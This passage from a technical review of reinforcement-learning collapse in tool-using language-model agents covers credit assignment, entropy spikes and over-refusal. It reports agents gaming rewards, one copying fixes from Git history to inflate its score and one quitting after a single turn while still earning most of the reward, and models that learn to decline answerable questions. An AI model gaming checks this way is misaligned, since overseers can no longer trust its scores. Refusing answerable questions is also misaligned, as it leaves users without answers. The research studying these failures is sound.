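| Trajectories with at least one call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct trajectory | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect trajectory | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The proposed cause is GRPO's coarse credit assignment, which discourages good tool calls when the trajectory ends badly and encourages the same calls when it ends well. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* derives the condition under which the discouragement outweighs the encouragement.

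The run used a common multi-turn version of GRPO that counts a trajectory's reward once per turn when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose that three of four trajectories are correct, each with two turns and 20 tool-call tokens, and the fourth is wrong, with four turns and 80 tool-call tokens. Six of the ten turns belong to correct trajectories, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of 0.4 ÷ 0.49, or +0.816, and the wrong one gets −0.6 ÷ 0.49, or −1.225.

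| | Three correct trajectories | One incorrect trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6 | 4 |
| Tool-call tokens | 60 | 80 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 10 | 20 |
| Advantage | +0.816 | −1.225 |
| Turns × advantage | +4.9 | −4.9 |
| Tool-call tokens × advantage | +49 | −98 |

The summed tool credit is −49, even though three of the four attempts succeeded. Across turns, the positive and negative advantages cancel exactly. They would also cancel across tool-call tokens if every turn had the same number of them, but the wrong trajectory has twice as many per turn. For any group with both right and wrong answers, scored 1 or 0, the total is:

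summed tool credit = number of turns × standard deviation × (tool-call tokens per turn in correct trajectories − tool-call tokens per turn in incorrect trajectories)

In the example, the total is 10 × 0.49 × (10 − 20), or −49. The number of turns and the standard deviation are always positive, so the total has the same sign as the difference in brackets. A higher success rate changes the size of the total but cannot make a negative total positive.

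The problem also occurs with standard GRPO, which counts each trajectory once, so counting rewards by turn does not cause it. In the same group, standard GRPO gives advantages of +0.577 and −1.732, and the summed tool credit is −104.

In the actual run, incorrect trajectories had more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones in 468 of 500 batches. The gap averaged 24 tokens per turn up to step 200 and 122 tokens after that.

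### How length and retries add to the problem

Many training recipes give every token in a batch equal weight, so a long trajectory counts for more than a short one. Suppose the three correct trajectories in the example have 200 tokens each and the wrong one has 800. With equal weight per token, the average tool credit is −49 ÷ 1,400, or −0.035. With equal weight per trajectory, each correct trajectory contributes 20 ÷ 200 × 0.816, or +0.082, and the wrong one contributes 80 ÷ 800 × −1.225, or −0.122. The average over the four trajectories is +0.031, so changing only the weighting reverses the sign.

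Tool credit was negative in 8.2% of the recorded batches when every trajectory had equal weight, but in 80.8% when every token did. Kevin-32B's constant length normalization also gives every token equal weight, and it was one of two changes that together delayed that model's junk output. The two studies used different models, tasks and forms of GRPO, so their results don't contradict each other, but equal token weights may stabilize one part of a model's behaviour and harm another.

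Failed calls make incorrect trajectories longer. In tests, the step-500 model called the tool again after 89% of failed first calls but only 12% of successful ones. It wrote a median of 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. If the final answer is wrong, all of this text receives a negative advantage, including any second call that fixed the bug in the first.

This suggests a loop in which calls fail, the model retries, and the retries add tool-call tokens to wrong trajectories. The update then discourages tool calls more strongly, and more of them fail. The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Discouraging tool calls should presumably make them rarer, yet the share of trajectories with a call rose slightly. The gap in tool-call tokens could also be a result of the failed calls rather than their cause, since failed calls lead to retries. The summed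 credit also lumps all tool-call tokens together, whereas the update acts on particular calls in particular contexts, and some of the discouraged calls were mistakes that the model should have stopped making.

### Correcting the credit

A stronger test is to change the credit and see whether performance improves. The remedy in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* is called Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), and it has three parts:

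- **Advantage Projection** adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token in a group, just enough to bring a negative average up to zero. In the example, the average is −49 ÷ 140, or −0.35. Tool-call tokens in correct trajectories rise from +0.816 to +1.166, and those in the wrong one rise from −1.225 to −0.875. The model still learns that the calls in correct trajectories were better, but the overall push against calling the tool disappears.
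- **Decision Contrast** compares the average reward of attempts that used the tool with that of attempts at the same problem that did not. It then adjusts the tokens that open a tool call or an answer in favour of whichever did better. The adjustment is smaller when there are few attempts of either kind.
- **Supervised Replay** stores tool calls from trajectories that ended in a correct answer. At each update, the model practises reproducing some of these calls in their original contexts.

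Adding TACA to multi-turn GRPO raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested. The score rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3B version, from 42.6% to 46.0% for the 7B version, and from 13.6% to 15.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved on programming problems, where its unit-test score rose from 42.0 to 53.7, and on the WebShop shopping task, where its success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

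These gains support treating tool calls separately, but they only partly support the idea that negative credit causes the decline. In the 1.5B version, removing Advantage Projection alone lowered the average by 3.0 points, removing Decision Contrast alone lowered it by 2.7, and removing Supervised Replay alone lowered it by 3.0. Practice on good calls therefore helped as much as correcting the credit, which is consistent with the benefit of alternating correction on BFCL-V3. Each model had only one training seed, so the differences between the parts may not be meaningful.

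The published figures on TACA's tool use don't show whether it prevents a late decline either, because they cover only the first 100 steps of training on the 1.5B model. The decline in the 3B model began after step 200.

### When the calls disappear

In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with an earlier method called ReTool used Python in only 1.5% of its trajectories over the first 100 steps, although the prompt required at least one code run. With TACA, the figure was 75.8%. Accuracy on the training problems was about the same, at 49.2% for ReTool and 48.1% for TACA, so the missing tool calls barely affected the reward. On the six benchmarks, however, the ReTool model averaged 28.6%, compared with 33.2% for TACA.

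Avoiding the tool probably worked better at the start. Before any training, the same model averaged 21.0% when it answered directly and only 5.5% when the prompt told it to use Python. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever approach currently works better. If the model stops calling the tool before it has learned to use it, later updates have almost no successful calls to reinforce.

In other tasks, an agent may lose little by not using the tool. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) studied an agent that can zoom in on parts of an image. They started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already use the tool, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships, such as which of two objects a person in a photograph is facing. They then tested it on 5,250 multiple-choice questions from another benchmark.

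The share of attempts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to about 2% by step 80. Accuracy rose over the same period, from 54.5% for the original Mini-o3 to 59.2%. Kim and colleagues call this drop in tool use "tool-use collapse", but it doesn't meet the definition used for training collapse because the model got better at its task.

The researchers suspect that tool calls decline because direct answers are easier to improve. A call adds steps and a new image to interpret, and each addition can introduce an error. The researchers do not claim to have proved this. A bias against long attempts does not fully explain the decline, because the training left attempts that exceeded the turn limit out of the update instead of scoring them as failures, and it used a form of GRPO intended to avoid favouring short responses.

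They also ran versions with other rules on tool use:

| Training | Tool use at start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% → 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0% → 0% | 57.8% |

The agent trained with the bonus for tool use zoomed in on every question but scored only 0.7 points higher than one that almost never zoomed in, so giving up the tool looks efficient on this benchmark.

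However, the agent that zoomed every time did not zoom well. When Kim and colleagues sampled 50 attempts at each training question, the regions it selected overlapped as much as the ordinary model's. In one photograph, the ordinary model kept zooming in on a man's upper body when the question was about what he was facing. The result therefore shows that frequent, repetitive zooming adds little, but not how much a model could gain from using the tool skilfully.

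Early tool use seems to have helped even though it faded. An entropy bonus raised accuracy to 62.9%, but only when the tool was available. Applying the bonus for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5%. The researchers compare the tool to scaffolding, since the model learns from what it sees through the tool and later answers without it. The entropy results are the best evidence for this view. The 1.1-point difference between ordinary training and a complete ban on the tool is small enough that another training run could plausibly reverse it.

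The strength of the entropy bonus had to change during training because fixed settings failed in early trials. A weak bonus did nothing, and a strong one led to mixed languages or repetitive loops. A bonus meant to preserve variety can therefore produce the same kind of degenerate text as other collapses.

Tool use also declined in a medical agent with a wider choice of image tools. That agent reached 46.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 47.2% with a bonus for tool use, and 48.8% with an entropy bonus. An agent that has stopped zooming in would be efficient on the spatial questions but possibly much worse at finding very small objects in large images. Mini-o3 was originally built for that task, where zooming in is often essential, and the study did not test it.

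### A discount for speed that stopped the work

An agent working on a whole code repository can't do its task without tool calls, because it needs them to search the files, edit the code and run tests. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system in which one AI model manages the training of another. The managing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines each run and proposes the next change, while people approve the expensive decisions. In the software experiments, the trained agents worked on real repositories, and hidden tests checked whether they had fixed the problem.

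One run with a 4-billion-parameter agent first developed the opposite problem, too many turns. Between steps 75 and 125, the share of held-out problems solved rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, but the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76. By then, 61% of attempts had more than 70 turns. Chen and colleagues use the term Echo Trap for attempts becoming excessively long and repetitive. Their filter for such attempts selects those that run past 60 turns and earn no correctness reward. They rejected this version of the agent and eventually kept another that solved slightly fewer problems, 31.5%.

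The score was also misleading in a run with a 9-billion-parameter model. An early version appeared to solve 48.8% of the problems. Its tool calls worked, but it was using them to copy the correct fixes from the repository's history, which it accessed through Git, the tool that records changes to the code. Its score was 31.0% once the team removed that history.

To discourage overlong attempts, the team tried multiplying the correctness reward by an efficiency factor:

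efficiency = 1 − 0.3 × (turns used ÷ maximum turns)

The factor looks mild, as even the longest attempt keeps 70% of its reward. The team tested it with a correctness reward that rose in steps and with one that rose continuously. Both agents stopped working:

| Step | Stepped reward: problems solved | Average turns | Continuous reward: problems solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 36.7 | 24.7% | 36.5 |
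| 50 | 18.0% | 7.3 | 19.2% | 6.2 |
| 100 | 9.3% | 3.0 | 17.7% | 4.2 |
| 150 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5% | 1.2 |

A control run with the continuous reward but no efficiency factor stayed usable for hundreds of steps, so the factor was necessary for the collapse. It probably wasn't sufficient, because the correctness reward also gave high scores to agents that solved nothing. With the continuous version, the average correctness reward rose from 0.83 at the start to 0.91 at step 150, when the agent solved almost no problems. This is probably because most of the tests in a repository already pass before any edits, so an agent that changes nothing still gets most of the reward.

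If the limit was 100 turns, an average attempt at the start earned about 0.83 × 0.89, or 0.74. The agent would earn more, about 0.91, by stopping after one turn and leaving the code alone. The stepped reward had a weaker form of the same flaw, as the average correctness reward fell only from 0.54 at the start to 0.50 after the collapse.

Even a small length discount has a large effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies small differences between them. When all attempts at a problem are correct, or all earn the same partial credit, length alone determines which behaviour the update reinforces.

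With the stepped reward, the share of groups with almost no variation in reward rose from 19.5% at the start of training to 100% by step 150. By then, all the attempts ended after one turn and earned about the same reward, so the agent had no better example to learn from.

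## Why can a run fail suddenly and not recover?

Bad habits and misplaced credit for tool calls damage a model gradually, but in many runs the final collapse takes only a few dozen steps. When Deng and colleagues trained search agents with ordinary GRPO, the reward dropped to zero within 300 steps for all four Qwen2.5 models they tried. A collapse that fast suggests a feedback loop in which each harmful update makes the next one more harmful. It is also unclear why the model doesn't recover, since it still sees the same kinds of questions and should in principle be able to relearn how to answer them.

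### How penalizing wrong answers can lower right ones

GRPO should make correct responses more likely. Deng and colleagues call it "lazy likelihood displacement" when the probability of a correct response stagnates or falls instead. For each stretch of text the model wrote, they subtract its log-probability before training from its log-probability after, then add up the differences over all turns. Displacement has occurred if the total is at or below a threshold close to zero. For example, if an update cuts the probability of a good search query from 0.40 to 0.30, that query adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.29, to the total.

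In one of their examples, the agent was asked who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. It made two attempts with much the same plan, nearly the same query and the same retrieved passages. It answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in the first and "North Queensland" in the second, which exact matching scores as wrong. GRPO therefore penalizes text in the second attempt that is almost identical to text it rewards in the first.

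A penalty on one token affects another more strongly when the model's internal representations at the two points are similar and the prediction error is large. The prediction error is the gap between the token the model wrote and the probabilities it had assigned. Suppose the same token appears in the same context in both attempts, and only one other token was possible. If the model gave the token a probability of 90%, the strength of the effect is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. At 50%, it is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, which is 25 times as large. The next penalty therefore has a much stronger effect on a model that has come to assign lower probabilities to its own good searches.

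The upward pushes from correct attempts grow in the same way, so lost confidence alone does not explain why the penalties outweigh them. Deng and colleagues argue that the penalties are stronger because wrong responses tend to contain less probable tokens. In their measurements, the model consistently assigned lower probability to wrong responses than to correct ones after step 80. Some wrong responses are also much longer, and their many improbable words add to the penalty. On a question about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, one failed attempt produced a long passage of nearly random words before it searched, while the successful attempt was short and confident. A similar imbalance in the number of tool-call tokens causes negative tool credit.

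Search results further lower the probability the model assigns to its own responses, because they differ from the text it would have written. In tests on the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Instruct models, this probability fell with each additional round of tool use.

### From slow decay to collapse

Deng and colleagues divide the decline into three phases, with these approximate steps in the run they plot in detail:

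- **Stagnation, up to step 60.** The reward rises, but correct responses become no more likely.
- **Steady decay, steps 60–120.** Correct responses become less likely while the reward keeps rising. The gradient norm looks normal.
- **Acceleration, after step 120.** The probability of correct responses drops sharply, the gradient norm shoots up, and training collapses. The reward starts to fall before the gradients explode.

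To check that the updates were responsible, the researchers took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and sampled eight responses to each of the first 50 training questions. For each question with both correct and incorrect responses, they restored the checkpoint, made a single GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. With checkpoints from iterations 120–140, that probability fell for more than half of these questions.

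This is strong evidence of displacement because the test isolates one update meant to raise that probability. However, the test covers one model and at most 50 questions, and a normal update combines many questions. It also doesn't prove that displacement causes the collapse that follows.

In both the base and instruct versions of the 3B model, entropy rose slowly and then sharply before the collapse. Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed, so a developer watching only those two measures would have seen no sign of a problem.

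The agent's first search query deteriorated most. Early in training, the model gave the query a higher probability than the text that followed the search results. By about step 110, the query had become less probable than that text, when around half of the wrong attempts began with a useful search. The first turn later degenerated into random words, making the responses useless before training had fully collapsed.

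### A penalty for lost probability

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy, LLDS, which adds a term to the GRPO loss that penalizes falls in probability. The term applies only to responses with a positive or zero advantage. For each turn, LLDS compares every token's log-probability with its value under the previous policy. If the turn as a whole has become less likely, the penalty covers the tokens whose log-probability fell.

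Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. The total is −0.2, so the penalty applies and adds up the two falls, giving 0.4. If the third token had gained 0.5 instead, the total would be +0.1 and there would be no penalty. The model can therefore still reword a good search without penalty, as long as the whole search doesn't become less likely.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches averaged over seven question-answering datasets. For the Qwen models, the GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse that Jin and colleagues reported.

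| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2 | 36.0 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0 | 48.0 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 21.2 | 37.4 | 76% |

The 3B Qwen base model had come to search only once per question, and LLDS alone did not change that. A variant that protects the final answer less strongly raised the average to more than two searches per question and the score to 44.0%. The 2026 conference abstract by Deng and colleagues gives the gain as 45.2%, but the rise from 31.2% to 44.0% is a gain of 41%. The larger figure matches the gain over a GRPO model that scored 30.3% after training on only one of the two datasets.

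Training stayed stable for longer with a stronger penalty on falling probabilities. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO collapsed at around step 200. With a penalty weight of 0.01, training collapsed at around step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it was still stable at step 500. This supports the idea that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse. But a strong penalty also keeps the policy close to its previous version, which might stabilize training whatever the cause of the collapse. The KL coefficient in these runs was only 0.001, so a comparison with a much stronger KL penalty would help to separate the two effects.

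### Entropy that rises and falls again

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* starts from almost the same mechanism but describes a different course. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with GRPO and a variant called GiGPO. The tasks were WebShop, search questions and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating food and putting it away. Entropy went through three phases, and the last two often repeated:

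1. Entropy falls as the agent learns the required format. The share of valid actions rises quickly and levels off. Models that had already practised the format before reinforcement learning almost skip this phase.
2. Entropy shoots up. The agent's attempts have become so alike that penalties on wrong ones also lower valid ones. Valid attempts were the most probable, so when they lose probability the distribution flattens.
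3. Entropy subsides. A flatter distribution produces more varied attempts, which interfere less with each other. Correct attempts gain probability again, the agent converges on them, and the conditions for the next spike return.

The researchers calculate an update's effect on a group by multiplying each attempt's advantage by its coupling and adding the results. Coupling measures how strongly an update on one attempt moves the whole group on average. In a group with two correct and six wrong attempts, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight have a coupling of 1, the sum is zero. If the coupling of the wrong attempts rises to 1.2 while the correct ones stay at 1, the sum is −0.69 and the group's average log-probability falls, so even a modest difference in coupling can make an update harmful.

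For Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, wrong attempts had stronger coupling than correct ones just before a spike. Just after it, the difference was much smaller and partly reversed. This timing fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from only one spike. The Echo Trap would make such spikes more likely because it makes attempts more alike.

A proposed remedy, SEAL, trains the model to separate correct and incorrect attempts in its internal representations. A small classifier uses the representation of each token to predict whether the token comes from a correct attempt. SEAL adds the classifier's error, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss, so the model learns representations that make the prediction easier. Developers can discard the classifier after training, so SEAL adds no computation when the agent is in use.

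SEAL's classifier can't distinguish a good search query from an exact copy of it in a failed attempt, because every token in an attempt gets the same label and two attempts with the same opening have identical representations until they first differ. But Deng and colleagues locate much of the damage in such copies.

SEAL made the biggest difference where ordinary training had failed. Llama-3.2-1B ended with a 0% success rate on WebShop under GRPO and 79.7% with SEAL. The averages over three runs are more modest:

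| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ALFWorld | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebShop | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 77.0% | 77.7% |

Both gains for Qwen2.5-7B are smaller than the variation between runs. The single-run comparison had shown larger gains, of 2.8 and 3.1 points. SEAL did smooth the entropy curves and reduce duplicated sentences, so it seems to affect the instability.

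### Void turns and exploding gradients

The large gradients at the end of a run can come from a few very unlikely tokens. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. An agent limited to a single turn trained smoothly, while the multi-turn version had repeated gradient spikes and collapsed.

In one closely examined multi-turn attempt, the model assigned high probabilities to its own tokens in the first turn, but the interpreter's output contained text to which it assigned very low probability. The model then wrote stretches of improbable text itself in turns two and three, and turn four was nonsense. Masking the interpreter's output from the training loss did not prevent this, because the model still read that output.

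Xue and colleagues derive how large a gradient a single token can produce. Part of the gradient's size depends on the probability the model gave the token. If there is only one alternative token, this part is 0.14 for a token with a probability of 90% and 1.40 for a token with a probability of 1%. It is about ten times as large for the improbable token, but it can never exceed 1.41, so it can't make the gradient explode by itself.

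The other part has no upper limit. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Xue and colleagues made several smaller updates from each large batch, so the policy had already changed before the later ones. If earlier updates raised a token's probability from 0.01% at sampling to 0.2%, the ratio would be 20. The clipping rule would switch off the update at that ratio if the advantage were positive, but not if it were negative, because the token's probability has risen when it should have fallen and the rule allows the update to lower it. The token then receives a penalty at 20 times the normal strength.

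Xue and colleagues tested two filters, one removing attempts with very high ratios and the other removing attempts with very improbable tokens, but neither made training stable. Their method, SimpleTIR, instead removes a whole attempt from the update if it contains even one void turn, which is a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. This keeps the improbable tokens out of the gradient and avoids penalizing good early turns for the later breakdown.

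With this filter, the 7-billion-parameter model had few gradient spikes during training and scored 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. A version trained without tools scored 22.1%, and one given ordinary multi-turn training scored lower than that.

If improbable tokens and large ratios were the whole problem, the other two filters, which remove attempts containing them, should not have failed. Xue and colleagues reply that good thresholds are hard to find and that these filters don't fix credit assignment. The second point suggests that the void-turn filter works partly because it means fewer good searches or calculations are unfairly penalized. LLDS is also meant to address this problem.

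The filter has to be in place early because, if every attempt contains a void turn, it removes the entire batch and the model has nothing to learn from.

### When every attempt earns the same penalty

Something similar can happen without a filter. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions that require evidence from several documents. The agent could read passages from a small prepared collection and had up to three turns. Its reward was the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. An answer in the wrong format, or one given without reading any evidence, received −2. The table compares ordinary GRPO with Dou's method, CIGPO, on 1,000 test questions. Badly formatted answers count as 0 in the F1 columns.

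| Step | GRPO: F1 | GRPO: format violations | CIGPO: F1 | CIGPO: format violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

At step 100, the GRPO agent still retrieved evidence in 96% of its attempts, but only 12% contained an answer. By step 150, it retrieved nothing and wrote random fragments in several scripts.

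The run did not recover because the penalty for bad formatting, though as large as before, no longer distinguished one attempt from another. In the training log for step 200, every sampled attempt earned exactly −2, so the rewards in every group had zero variance and the policy loss, the part of the loss that comes from rewards, was zero. Another 100 steps of the same training would update the model 100 more times without any information about which outputs are better.

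The model could escape the deadlock only by chance. Dou's groups had just two attempts each because of limited hardware. If one attempt in 1,000 were valid, about 0.2% of pairs would be mixed, meaning they contained both valid and invalid attempts, compared with 0.8% of groups of eight. Larger groups would have helped much more before the deadlock. At step 100, when 9.5% of attempts were valid, about 17% of pairs would have been mixed, compared with 55% of groups of eight. These estimates assume that every attempt has the same chance of being valid. Dou acknowledges that the small groups may be partly responsible for the deadlock.

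The recipe's KL penalty and entropy term still contributed to the update. The KL coefficient was 0.1, twice the upper end of the typical range, so the penalty should have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, but it had not done so by step 200.

The deadlock also can't explain how the collapse began. At step 50, 79% of the GRPO agent's answers had a valid format, so the attempts in many pairs must have differed in reward, and training favoured the valid attempt in any pair that had one valid and one invalid. Something else drove violations up to 90% over the next 50 steps. Possible causes are lazy likelihood displacement and noise from the small groups, which matters because GRPO magnifies even trivial differences in reward.

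CIGPO preserves differences in reward between attempts by also rewarding the turns before the answer. After the agent reads a passage, a frozen copy of the original model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that passage. The turn's reward is the log-probability with the passage minus the log-probability without it. If a passage raises the probability from 5% to 20%, the turn gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, while a turn with a useless passage gets about zero. Two attempts that both end in a format violation can then still receive different rewards if one searched better than the other. CIGPO standardizes these rewards separately from the final F1 rewards because the two are on different scales.

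CIGPO's rewards for reading evidence can restore a signal only while the agent is still reading. In the fully collapsed model, no attempt retrieved anything, so CIGPO would have had nothing to reward. It is therefore better suited to preventing collapse than reversing it. The rewards also don't teach the agent to format its answer. By this measure, attempts with format violations had gathered more useful evidence on average (2.97) than attempts with well-formatted wrong answers (2.10).

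Dou ran each method only once and didn't test the parts of CIGPO separately. Early trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unstable under both methods. Even in the successful run, exact matches fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, while F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer, improved.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Software can also make a run unstable. Most training systems use one program to sample text quickly and another to compute gradients. Both use the same model weights, but they round numbers differently and calculate in a different order, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch contributes to collapse, which Deng and colleagues discuss as a rival explanation.

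Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 1% and the trainer gives it 0.2%. The token then appears in the training data five times as often as it would under the trainer's probabilities, so its advantage gets five times the weight it should. Multiplying the token's update by the probability ratio, 0.2 ÷ 1, corrects this on average.

Small differences between the trainer's and the sampler's token probabilities compound over long attempts. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher than the sampler's for each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the whole text is 1.01 to the power of 500, or about 145. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but multi-turn agents write long texts, so the differences can accumulate over more tokens.

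This ratio differs from the one in GRPO's clipping rule, which compares the current policy's probabilities with those of the earlier policy that produced the batch. In many systems, the trainer calculates both sets of probabilities. The clipping ratio then starts at exactly 1 even if the sampler's probabilities were quite different, so it doesn't show the mismatch.

Developers have adopted several corrections since 2025. One weights each token by the trainer's probability for it divided by the sampler's, with a cap so that a few tokens can't dominate. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.2% and the trainer gives it 1%, the ratio is 5, but a cap of 2 reduces the weight to 2. The cap makes the correction less exact but less noisy. A stricter version drops tokens or whole responses whose ratio is too far from 1.

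Other corrections make the two programs agree more closely in the first place. One is to switch from BF16, the 16-bit number format many systems use, to FP16, which rounds about eight times more finely but covers a narrower range. Another applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The sampler and the trainer may choose different subnetworks, so the trainer can reuse the sampler's choices.

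None of these corrections removes lazy likelihood displacement, which can occur even if the two programs agree perfectly.

### Which explanations compete?

Researchers disagree mainly about what starts the collapse. Deng and colleagues blame penalties on text that correct and incorrect attempts share. Xue and colleagues blame improbable tokens that follow unfamiliar tool output, and Liu and colleagues blame the mismatch between programs. Deng and colleagues object that neither other account explains why PPO is more stable than GRPO in search tasks, since a PPO agent reads the same kind of search results and can run on the same software.

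The objection is reasonable, but PPO isn't always more stable. It also collapsed in the RAGEN experiments, where it was less stable than GRPO on Frozen Lake. PPO could also have the same mismatch but be less affected by it, because its advantage estimates are less noisy.

In Deng and colleagues' runs, correct responses stopped gaining probability long before the gradients exploded, and the reward also began to fall before that. Exploding gradients therefore can't have started the decline in those runs, although they may have completed it. Unfamiliar tool output could still have contributed from the beginning, and Deng and colleagues include it in their explanation.

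These mechanisms can reinforce each other. Penalties on text that good and bad responses share make the good responses less probable, and less probable tokens produce larger gradients. A less confident model also writes more malformed turns. Once every attempt fails in the same way, the rewards no longer differ and the run is stuck. This sequence is plausible but unproven, and the evidence for its parts comes from different tasks.

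The spiral that Deng and colleagues describe and the cycle in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* both begin with interference between similar attempts, but the spiral ends in collapse, while the cycle usually corrects itself. The difference may depend on whether the model still produces some correct attempts when entropy is at its highest. GRPO can reinforce those attempts, which brings entropy down. Without them, the rewards become uniform and can no longer guide the model's recovery. This might be what happened to Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop, where the reward fell to zero after a spike.

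## Why does an agent learn to refuse questions it can answer?

A model that declines every question may show none of the garbled output or exploding gradients of other collapses, and its average reward may even be rising. In the best-documented cases, developers wanted the model to say when it didn't know an answer instead of inventing one, so they penalized errors or gave a small reward for declining. The model then began to decline questions that it would almost certainly have answered correctly, even though it would have received more reward for answering them.

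### When declining pays

Under a common scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q)

The expected reward for answering is above zero when q, the chance of being right, is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 82% with a penalty of 4.5.

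Che and colleagues simulate a model that faces equal numbers of easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. At a penalty of 4.5, an answer to an easy question earns +0.45 on average and an answer to a hard one earns −3.4. The average reward then depends on what the model answers:

| Behaviour | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | −1.475 |
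| Answers a tenth of each kind | 10% | −0.148 |
| Answers a hundredth of each kind | 1% | −0.015 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 50% | +0.225 |

As a model moves down the first four rows, its reward steadily rises and its coverage steadily falls. The designers wanted the behavior in the last row, which has a higher reward than any of the first four.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

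Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and declining as a gate. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−v)

where v is a number that training adjusts. A v of 2 gives an 88% chance of answering, 0 gives 50%, and −5 gives 0.7%.

If each question had its own v, training would raise it for easy questions and lower it for hard ones, and the agent would end up close to the ideal policy. But a neural network uses the same parameters to set v for many questions. In the simplified model, v is a bias shared by all questions plus a gain multiplied by a signal, the agent's internal indication of how likely it is to be right. Lowering the bias makes the agent less likely to answer every question. At the start, when the agent answers nearly everything, each easy question pushes the bias up with strength 0.45 and each hard one pushes it down with strength 3.4. The bias therefore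 falls, and the agent starts to refuse easy questions as well as hard ones.

The model could still answer the easy questions by increasing the gain, so that a strong signal outweighs the low bias. But it learns about its accuracy only when it answers, so it learns more slowly as it answers less often. The signal also cannot exceed 1, so the gain has to become large, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the gain required.

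### Why the KL penalty doesn't restore the answers

The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original willingness to answer. For a single question, the combined push on v is

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the KL coefficient. The first part of the bracket is the push from the reward, and the last term is the pull from the KL penalty. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The reward can then no longer teach the model that easy questions are worth answering, and the KL penalty has lost its grip at the same point.

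The KL penalty also does little to discourage total refusal. If the model initially answers 88% of both kinds of question, its KL divergence from that starting point after it stops answering is ln(1 ÷ 0.12), or 2.12. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02, while switching to total refusal raises the reward before the penalty by about 1.30. The coefficient would have to exceed about 0.6, more than ten times the upper end of the typical range, to make total refusal worse than the starting behaviour.

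The penalty's effect depends on the direction in which the recipe measures divergence between the current policy and the reference model. The usual penalty averages over what the current policy writes, so answers that the policy no longer gives have little effect on it. The reverse version averages over what the reference model would write. It grows without limit as the policy's chance of answering approaches zero, so it would keep the policy giving some answers.

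Che and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the shortfall in average reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so ten times as much training leaves about a tenth of the shortfall. On a chart, the model appears to learn quickly at first and then converge.

The collapse needs three conditions, and in the mathematical model it disappears if any one of them is missing:

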